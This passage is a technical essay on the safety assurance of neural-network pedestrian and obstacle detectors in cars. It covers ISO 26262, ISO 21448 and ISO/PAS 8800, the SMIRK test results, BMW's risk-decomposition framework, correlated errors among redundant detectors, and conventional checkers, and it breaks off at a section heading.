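Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed whether 75 of these methods would work for a trained model. Of the 34 that concern individual software units, about 40%, roughly 14, do not apply at all because they are about source code. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no meaning for a network. Other methods, such as testing with values at the boundaries of the permitted range, apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break connections in a network or change its weights. The remaining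 methods need adapting. For example, reviewers cannot walk through a network line by line as they would a program, so they need some other way to examine how it produces its outputs.

ISO 26262 highly recommends many of the methods that apply unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs. The analysis also assumed that developers use machine learning only inside individual units. Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because retraining can change such a network's internal structure and leave assessors with no stable parts to check.

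The follow-up paper *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) added eight coding guidelines, bringing the total to 83 methods, and assessed the requirements of Part 6 one at a time. The table summarises its assessments of 52 methods. The other 31 concern software architecture and integration, for which Salay and Czarnecki assumed conventional programming.

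| Methods | Number | Use for a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Generally not applicable |
| Design principles for units | 10 | Not applicable (e.g. limited use of pointers) |
| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Applicable, but without standard forms |
| Error detection and handling | 10 | Applicable, some only in part |
| Verification of units | 8 | Mostly dependent on understanding the model |
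| Unit testing | 5 | Four applicable at least in part, one not |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | Applicable to whatever the developer can specify |
| Structural coverage | 3 | Replaceable by similar measures for networks |

Salay and Czarnecki traced most of the difficulty to two obstacles. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or explain what a network does by reading its weights. They calculated the share of verification and testing methods that remain usable, counting each method once if the standard recommends it and twice if it highly recommends it, and averaged the results over the four ASILs. When only the specification was missing, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remained usable. When the only obstacle was an unreadable model, the figures were 26% and 97%. A pedestrian network faces both obstacles, so by this count it can keep at most 26% of the verification methods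 and 52% of the testing methods.

These figures are for the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The exact counts may be different in the current text, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024.

### A specification for part of the problem

Salay and Czarnecki proposed several repairs. One was for developers to check, before using machine learning, whether ordinary code could meet the safety requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning, but a programmer can write code that detects all obstacles within 10 metres from radar or laser measurements. If the car only has to avoid obstacles, it is enough to detect them all, which covers pedestrians too. SMIRK uses radar to find obstacles but does not brake for all of them, so it still depends on the network to tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone.

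Where learning is necessary, developers should specify as much as they can. A pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, so a check can reject any taller detection. An image that shows a pedestrian still shows one if everything in it moves one pixel to the right or if snow starts to fall. Such rules apply even to images that nobody has collected. Developers can use them to generate training data, test the network or check its output while the car is driving. But many wrong detections are also less than eight feet tall, so the rules exclude some errors but don't give an error rate.

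A neural network normally fails some of its tests, which is hard to reconcile with Part 6. Salay and Czarnecki point out that Part 6 treats every failure on a known test case as serious, at every ASIL, because a programmer can correct a known error in code. Retraining a network may replace its errors with others. Salay and Czarnecki think the acceptable error rate should depend on the safety requirement and its ASIL, but they give no rate for any level. Salay and colleagues had already doubted in 2017 that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. They recommended fault tolerance, for example adding a second recogniser with a different model and training set, because a disagreement between the two can reveal an error.

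### Harm without a fault

Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 counts a danger as a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. This excludes performance insufficiencies, such as a detector missing a pedestrian even though its equipment is working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

Its procedure, as Borg and colleagues describe it, starts with specifying the function and analysing how it could cause harm. For each unacceptable risk, the developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture. They then test the known dangerous scenarios and explore the system's behaviour more widely to find unknown ones. When they find one, they add it to the known scenarios and, if the risk is too high, change the function or restrict its use. They stop when the known scenarios are safe enough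 and the chance of meeting an unknown dangerous one is small enough.

SMIRK went through this loop. The safety cage was meant to be the project's main contribution, but it proved unreliable at close range during development. It confused pedestrians with cylinders, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Later tests confirmed that the detector needed the cage, because without it, the detector mistook some cones and spheres for pedestrians.

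ISO 21448 gives a reason to measure a network's errors but does not assign an ASIL to the result. Salay and Czarnecki found that a draft of the standard dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but had no software development requirements comparable to those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The published standard does have an annex on the implications for machine learning, and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists it among the relevant documents.

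### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in an AI element. A single safety argument for a pedestrian-detection network can therefore cover flipped bits, programming mistakes and missed pedestrians. The document mainly concerns machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

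ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. Its subjects include safety requirements for the AI element, the quality and completeness of the data, verification, and the assurance argument. The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

SMIRK predates the document, but its safety case gives an idea of what such work involves. The developers followed AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 items of evidence. Their data requirements call for images of pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and seen from every angle. The box marking a pedestrian's correct position may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any direction. Each requirement on the data supports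 a requirement on the network, which supports the requirement on the brake, so an assessor who doubts a claim can trace it back to the images.

ISO's description of ISO/PAS 8800 refers to properties from which developers can construct a convincing claim, but it mentions neither ASILs nor thresholds. Critics have objected that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a target for each component. The committee responsible for it is still working on measurement and started a technical report in June 2026, which DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists as a project. Technical reports are informative, so even if this one suggests thresholds, manufacturers will not have to meet them.

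ISO plans to replace the specification with a series of full international standards, and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set requirements for all kinds of AI, leaving machine learning and particular applications to later parts. Both projects are at an early stage, and a developer who needs requirements specific to a trained detector will have to wait for the later parts, which do not exist yet.

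### The next edition of ISO 26262

The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. A 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* began on 14 October 2026 and will run until early January. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists Part 6, which matters most for a network, at the earlier stage of working draft. In its slides *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), the engineering company HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027.

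Some in the industry expect the new edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists AI among the topics the new edition needs to cover. Adapted methods would help with the 40% of unit-level techniques that do not apply to a trained model. The standard would still not cover pedestrians missed by equipment that has no fault, because the draft of Part 8 still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. A detector's error rate would therefore still fall under ISO 21448 and the new AI series.

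### A reliability figure for pedestrian detection

The standards leave the number open, so researchers have tried to derive one. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that future standards set a minimum "functional reliability" for each driving function, much as ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware. The paper applies this idea to detecting pedestrians ahead of a self-driving car in a city, and covers only networks that stay unchanged after training.

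Their figure combines three measures. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are real pedestrians. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network detects. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the predicted box fits the pedestrian. It is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Si and colleagues suggested measuring all three at distances of 10–20 and 30–50 metres, since a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h.

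One version of the figure is a single weighted score in which recall counts most. Such a score can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose recall has a weight of 0.6, and precision and IoU have weights of 0.2 each. A detector with a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.90 scores 0.918. Another with a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.97 and an IoU of 0.85 scores 0.912. The first detector scores higher although it misses more than three times as many pedestrians.

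The other version keeps the three measures separate and accepts a detector only if their combined values fall inside a region that experts have judged safe. If that region includes a minimum recall, accurate bounding boxes cannot compensate for missed people. But Si and colleagues did not say where the region should lie, and they left the weights, the minimum values and the corresponding ASILs to later work.

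They also treated precision mainly as a matter of passenger comfort, although they mentioned that false alarms could cause unnecessary emergency braking. This conflicts with the SMIRK hazard analysis. If false alarms can cause ghost braking, precision supports the safety goal with the stricter ASIL. The two teams had different vehicles in mind, but ghost braking endangers the car behind whether or not the braking car drives itself.

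Si and colleagues suggested that the car accept a pedestrian only if the network detects one in at least two of three frames. They calculated that this voting would raise a detector's average precision from 90.2% to 97.3%. They treated average precision as the probability of detecting a pedestrian, which it is not, and assumed that the frames are independent. If 95% of misses are followed by another miss in the next frame, as in the earlier tracker example, two-out-of-three voting leaves the figure at 90.2%.

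Another proposal measures errors in position, which are more relevant to braking. Suppose the network places pedestrians one metre too close on average, with a standard deviation of one metre. If it places someone 30 metres ahead, the most likely true distance is 31 metres, and a normal distribution gives a 99.87% chance that the true distance is more than 28 metres. (Si and colleagues give 99.73%, which is the probability of being within three standard deviations in either direction.) A braking controller can use this margin directly. However, the evidence for a normal distribution came from one detector, and the margin applies only to pedestrians that the network has detected.

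### From a braking requirement to detection thresholds

The SMIRK team started from the behaviour of the car. Their top requirement is that it should brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From the "if", they derived a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. From the "only if", they derived a requirement to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. Four seconds at the maximum speed of 70 km/h correspond to 78 metres, which fits the 80-metre range in the detailed requirements:

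- The network identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

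The derivation is careful until the last step, where the numbers come from other sources. The team took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and checked in the simulator that it was workable. An earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Nobody calculated how often a car that just met these limits would hit someone or brake unnecessarily.

In the four seconds before a predicted collision, the network sees 40 images, and one positive result can be enough to trigger the brakes. If errors were independent, the false-positive limit of 0.1% per image would allow ghost braking in roughly 4% of encounters with a traffic cone. At one encounter an hour, that is 0.04 events per hour, four million times the 10⁻⁸ per hour that Lohn's compilation pairs with ASIL D. The ASIL D figure covers only hardware faults, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how far the limit is from the level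 the hazard could be assigned.

### How the detector performed

Engineers who had not worked on the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The table shows the four main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
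| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates how often the detector found pedestrians. Borg and colleagues divided the correct detections by all images, including several thousand that contained no pedestrian, so even a perfect network would have scored below 100%. Among images with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the cage.

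Without the cage, the detector produced too many false positives. With the cage, it met the false-positive limit but failed the last requirement as worded. The paper's results table lists a limit of 3% of sequences instead of 1%, and the team used the 3% limit to count the requirement as met.

The cage also did more harm than the averages show. It caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to brake. Of these, 2,546 were images of the road worker. The three pedestrians followed the same routes, so each appears within 50 metres in about 30,700 images. The cage therefore made the system miss the road worker in over 8% of the images at that range, above the 7% limit. It caused only 13 additional misses of the businesswoman. Presumably the worker's clothes looked too different from those of the three people in the training data.

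Children had the worst overall results, so Borg and colleagues checked them separately and found that the results for this group met every limit. The poor results came mostly from beyond 80 metres, where children fill only a few pixels. The road worker's overall results looked better because the cage rejected him only at close range. But once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK keeps it rejected, so a single rejection could stop the car from braking for him at all.

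### Why average precision is the wrong measure

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. A perfect detector scores 1. The SMIRK team used this score to choose between trained versions of their network, but their tables show that it is little help in assessing either hazard.

| Change caused by the safety cage | Errors before | Errors after | Average precision before | Average precision after |
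|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Missed road worker, all distances | 54 | 2,600 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| False positives within 80 m (development tests) | 444 | 13 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Misses at close range rose almost 18-fold, while average precision fell by less than one percentage point. In the developers' earlier tests, the cage removed 97% of the false positives, and average precision barely changed. A team that compared the two versions by average precision would have overlooked both the drop in false positives and the rise in close-range misses.

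Part of the reason is that the score covers all confidence thresholds, whereas a car uses one. SMIRK accepts a detection with a confidence of at least 0.448, and only the errors at that setting can affect the brakes. The score also gives the same weight to a child 95 metres away as to a road worker 15 metres away. Without the cage, the detector missed pedestrians in 4,255 images, but the missed pedestrians were within 80 metres in only 210 of them.

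Average precision also depends on how well the boxes fit. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as false if its IoU was below 0.5. In one of their examples, the network's box was much smaller than the correct one, probably because a single outlying pixel of the pedestrian had enlarged the correct box. The detection counted as a false positive, although braking would have been right. With the cage in place, all the remaining false positives were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, mostly distant children, rather than cones, pyramids or other shapes, so none would have caused ghost braking.

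A benchmark of ordinary street photographs adds another difficulty, because its operational profile differs from that of a particular brake. Single photographs also cannot show whether the detector misses pedestrians in several consecutive images. The requirement on five-image sequences, which SMIRK's cage failed, addresses this at least in part.

### Tests of the whole brake

The team also tested the complete system in simulated drives. The relevant conditions, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 drives that covered every pair of conditions, and added 13 with spheres, cubes, cones or pyramids in place of pedestrians. They then repeated all 38 drives with small random changes.

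SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In the 25 original drives, it avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The network recognised the pedestrian in the first possible image, but the car only slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. The test counted as passed because the requirement was to start braking. Even a perfect detector can therefore leave the outcome of an accident almost unchanged, and image-based scores would not show this.

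The number of drives is also small for a claim about an integrity level. By the 3/n rule, 50 successful drives with pedestrians support a failure probability of at most 6% per encounter, and 26 with shapes support at most 12%. Even these bounds assume drives drawn at random from real use, but the team chose its drives to cover combinations. The road worker appeared in only four of the original drives, too few to expose the problem with the cage.

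SMIRK's world is deliberately simple, with single-lane country roads in clear daylight, the sun overhead and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. Even there, the detector found only 84% of pedestrians who were partly cut off by the edge of the picture, and 78% with the cage. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the shapes share a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the drives.

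They consider the false-alarm tests especially limited, because nothing appears in the simulator unless a script puts it there. The background hardly varies apart from moving clouds, and the only objects the network could mistake for a pedestrian are five geometric shapes. The result for ghost braking, the hazard with the stricter ASIL, therefore comes from simulated roads without animals, road signs, parked bicycles or advertisements showing people.

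## Automated driving: dividing a vehicle-level risk target among redundant parts

SMIRK's developers borrowed their detection thresholds from earlier work, and their system had an attentive driver as a backup. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away until the car asks them to take over, so the developer needs a better reason for accepting a given error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, derives acceptable error rates from accident statistics. BMW used the method for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The published examples are simplified and do not use BMW's own numbers.

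The problem is much easier with an attentive driver. A lane-keeping assistant could steer so hard that the driver cannot hold the wheel, but a simple limiter on the steering force, developed to ASIL D, prevents this without relying on a camera. The driver can correct a gentler drift, so it usually rates only QM. One such failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a road test can demonstrate that rate. At Level 3 nobody corrects the drift, so the safety of the car depends on its perception.

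Werling and colleagues argue that the existing standards leave a gap. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a detector. ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk criterion down into component performance, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done this and given the AI component its target error rates. It also recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

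### From accident statistics to one scenario

The framework starts from a "positive risk balance", which means that switching the system on must reduce the average risk. For each grade of injury, the requirement is

k × λ_system < λ_human

where λ is the number of injury events per hour and k is a safety factor above 1. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours. The limits, before applying k, are therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or fatal injuries and 10⁻⁸ for fatal ones. Restricting the system to easier roads can make these limits stricter, because human drivers may have fewer accidents there too.

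Developers then divide the total among hazardous scenarios. For a brief scenario that demands a reaction, the injury rate is

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

where λ_s is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b is the probability that the car behaves wrongly in it, p_c is the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes the injury.

Some scenarios need no safety requirement. A tree falls just in front of the car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is small enough to accept.

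In another scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes. This happens about once in 50 hours. A car that fails to react always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal, so without any reaction there would be 2 × 10⁻³ fatal crashes per hour. The example allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all fatal accidents. The permitted probability of failing to react is then

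p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters.

ISO 26262 offers no way to convert p_b into an ASIL, so the ASIL comes from a separate calculation. The scenario is rare (E2), the driver cannot intervene (C3) and the crash can kill (S3), which gives ASIL B. However, one failure in two million encounters, at one encounter per 50 hours, is a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. This rate is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and Lohn's compilation pairs it with ASIL D rather than ASIL B. The developer therefore uses ASIL B methods against programming and hardware faults, but must meet a much more demanding target for missed obstacles. Werling and colleagues would like a future standard to connect ASILs to failure rates, as IEC 61508 does for SILs, and to let developers choose the underlying risk criterion.

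### Three sensors and a vote

Testing the whole car against this target would take about two million encounters without a failure, far too many to stage on a test track. The example design therefore uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each sensor has its own neural network, trained on separate data. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle, so an error in only one of them cannot make the car fail to brake or brake needlessly.

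Suppose the team stages the scenario 1,000 times, and the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework estimates each probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), so that a sensor with a perfect record does not get a probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (One of the paper's examples misprints them as ten times smaller.) The vote fails if two or more sensors miss:

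p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The team would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system. Knowing how the system combines its sensors reduces the testing by a factor of about 90.

The result is still 22 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If no sensor missed anything, about 2,450 encounters would be enough. These figures are average estimates without the margin of a 95% confidence bound, and they hold only if the sensors fail independently.

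### Late detections and over-fitting

A sensor can also detect an obstacle too late, so the framework models the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, and how this depends on the conditions, instead of counting only hits and misses. In one made-up example, a team tests which conditions matter by changing the other car's position, its angle, the speed of approach and the rain one at a time. After 100 runs, it finds no effect of the angle. It then tests all 16 combinations in 96 runs and finds that the angle does matter, partly because its effect depends on speed.

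The team links these distributions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, and simulates the scenario 100,000 times. In the blocked-lane example, the probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The hourly risk from this one scenario is more than seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which could account for at most a fifth of these injuries, so most of the risk must come from braking too late.

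In the simulation, most of the risk comes from the car's own speed. At higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. Lowering the system's top speed would make it much less useful, and removing the filter that delays the car's reaction would cause more false braking. The team instead meets the example's risk target without a better detector by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, where congestion pushes vehicles into its path.

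Learned components need extra care in these tests because a network can over-fit, adapting to peculiarities of the examples used to develop it and scoring better on them than it will on the road. Werling and colleagues require validation data that was not used in development. They advise restricting developers' access to this data so that it cannot influence their choices, even indirectly.

Choosing among many versions creates a similar problem. A network that misses 3 in every 1,000 obstacles has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random encounters without a miss. If a team tried 20 such versions, each on its own 1,000 encounters, there would be a 64% chance that at least one missed nothing. The framework's formula would then estimate that version's miss probability at a third of its true value.

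### Splitting ASIL D into two ASIL B requirements

ISO 26262 allows developers to lower the level of individual parts that back each other up, which is called ASIL decomposition. For example, two elements developed to ASIL B can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the level of the original requirement, so ASIL D can also be split into C and A, or D and QM. The rule is attractive for neural networks because it seems to replace one level that they cannot reach with two lower ones.

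The rule has two main conditions. The elements must be sufficiently independent, so that a single cause does not defeat both, and each must fulfil the original safety requirement by itself. Two separately developed programs that each switch off an overheating battery can meet the second condition, because either can do so alone.

A sensor channel's integrity level can be lowered only if the channel meets the safety requirement on its own, which a detector that sometimes misses obstacles cannot do. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that all three channels in their example must keep the original ASIL B, even though voting among them makes a miss less likely and protects the car from a fault in any one channel. Restating the requirement as a probability would not help, since a channel that failed only once in two million encounters would not need the other channels. Werling and colleagues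 suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and missed detections combine, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind it.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car fails to brake only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

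Now suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, spray from a lorry blinds both channels. Each channel still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but the probability that both miss becomes

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The spray causes only a tenth of each channel's misses, yet it makes a joint miss a hundred times more likely. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no joint miss at all.

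Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The table applies the formula to two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000.

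| Error correlation | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 500-fold |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91-fold |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10-fold |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7-fold |

The second channel provides most of its theoretical benefit only when the correlation is about as small as the miss probability. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, a team would need about 2.7 million encounters to show with 95% confidence that the correlation is below 0.001. Testing the pair directly for a joint failure rate of one in a million would take 3 million encounters, so proving independence by statistics alone saves almost no testing.

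Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing that a car's perception is clearly safer than human drivers in Germany would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.01, the number would rise to 37 billion.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts separate, smaller test targets for redundant channels, but only if developers verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistical model. Werling and colleagues model the dependence when they can identify its cause. For example, radar and lidar both sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from the background, so the framework estimates their performance specifically for stationary objects. This works for conditions that the engineers have thought of,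 but an unknown shared cause appears in the data only as occasional simultaneous failures, if at all.

### How often networks fail on the same inputs

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and objects in small photographs. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights hardly changed it. Separate training data reduced it more, from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. Training networks specifically to avoid each other's errors brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

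The networks' errors coincided most where the networks were most confident, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in the most confident quarter of images. Some of these images may have been mislabelled, which would count as an error for every network. If mislabelling doesn't explain the correlation, the result weakens the case for voting, because a second network helps least when the first is confidently wrong.

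Detectors in a driving simulator show a similar range. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors on the same 2,000 camera images. One detector alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. All five were wrong together on 4.4% of objects. If their errors were independent and each had the first detector's error rate, all five would be wrong together on only 0.03%.

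The share of objects on which both detectors made errors depended on the pair. It was 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, and 15.6% for two versions of YOLO. If the detectors in each pair are about equally accurate, these shares imply error correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.7. But the highest share, 15.8%, was for SSD and a YOLO version, so using different designs does not guarantee fewer shared errors.

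Different views of the scene can also help. When Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the correlation fell to about 0.25. Nagao and Machida gained less when they gave one detector images from five cameras, and shared errors remained on 9.7% of objects. Their cameras were at most 60 cm from the centre of the car, so the views differed far less, and the outer cameras could not see everything the central one saw.

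Other kinds of image recognition show the same pattern. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten networks on hyperspectral images, which record many more colour bands than an ordinary camera. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, and the 17 models together were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

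More accurate networks may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate language models coincided more often. A plausible reason is that improvement first removes the mistakes particular to each model and leaves those on questions that are hard for all of them. If this also holds for detectors, the correlation between channels' errors could rise as each channel improves.

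Separately written versions of conventional software also often fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found in a classic experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 versions of one program written by AI coding agents. They ran each version on a million random inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

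None of these experiments tested a camera, a lidar and a radar together on real roads, the combination that matters most for the BMW example. Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer errors than two networks that process the same image. Even so, a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the thousandfold improvement in the table to tenfold. Physical diversity also does not protect against every fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the measurements of different sensors relative to each other while each sensor still appears to work normally.

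### A transformer with several sensors

Voting requires each channel to reach its own conclusion. Many newer systems instead combine the sensor data inside one network, which can use clues too weak to rely on from any single sensor. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile such a network with ISO 26262.

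In this concept, each type of sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns raw data into a list of numbers. The encoders write into one shared representation. A transformer combines their contributions, and separate decoders turn the result into object positions or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance.

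Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent elements of an ASIL decomposition. They compare the transformer, which weights the encoders' contributions, to a voter. They do not assign an ASIL to any part or show that an encoder could fulfil a safety requirement by itself. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves three tasks to future work: verifying that the encoders are independent, monitoring the shared representation, and testing what happens when a sensor fails.

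The proposed implementation also weakens the independence claim. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills the gaps between them, and aligns the result with the image. A single vision transformer then processes the combined data. The lidar and camera therefore share a calibration, an encoder and all later processing. A calibration fault or an error in the shared network could affect both, and no separate voter would detect it.

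Other fused networks varied in how well they tolerated losing sensor data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), two networks lost 89% and 95% of their average precision when the only lidar points left were those in a 90-degree sector in front of the car. The network in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with sensors randomly switched off, kept 85% of its average precision without the camera and 67% without the lidar. Training can therefore make a fused network less dependent on one sensor, but developers would still need evidence that a car could brake for obstacles in its path after its network lost a third of its average precision. These tests also covered only missing data, which is easier to notice than plausible but wrong data.

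### A conventional checker that carries the level

If ASIL D is split into D and QM, a conventional checker could be assigned the full ASIL D requirement, and the network would need no ASIL. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, recommend looking for such designs first. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for a critical function. The alternatives, such as choosing simpler models or restricting what a network may learn, reduce the abilities that made the network attractive.

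Their preferred design keeps an independent safety function that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The AI controls the plant within the limits this function enforces. A monitor watches the state of the plant and returns control to the old control program if the AI performs badly. An AI mistake then causes at most an unnecessary shutdown, which is a reliability problem and much easier to tolerate. To argue that the design is safe, engineers have to show only that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. The AI could even continue learning in service, because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works.

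Some systems have no separate safety function, so the monitor and the old control program must keep them safe. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the developer then has to prove:

- The monitor detects a departure from the permitted limits and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old control program can avoid an unsafe state from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

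The first claim depends on how quickly the system can become dangerous. A chemical tank may take minutes to overheat. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 111 metres from 130 km/h. A checker for motorway speeds must therefore recognise obstacles about four times as far away as a checker for traffic jams.

The level a monitor must meet depends on the level of the AI component it checks. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that developers can verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and with a mechanism that brings the car to a safe state. Under the permitted splits, an ASIL B monitor is enough only if the AI component also meets ASIL B. If the AI component meets no level, the monitor has to meet ASIL D.

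### When there is no simple check

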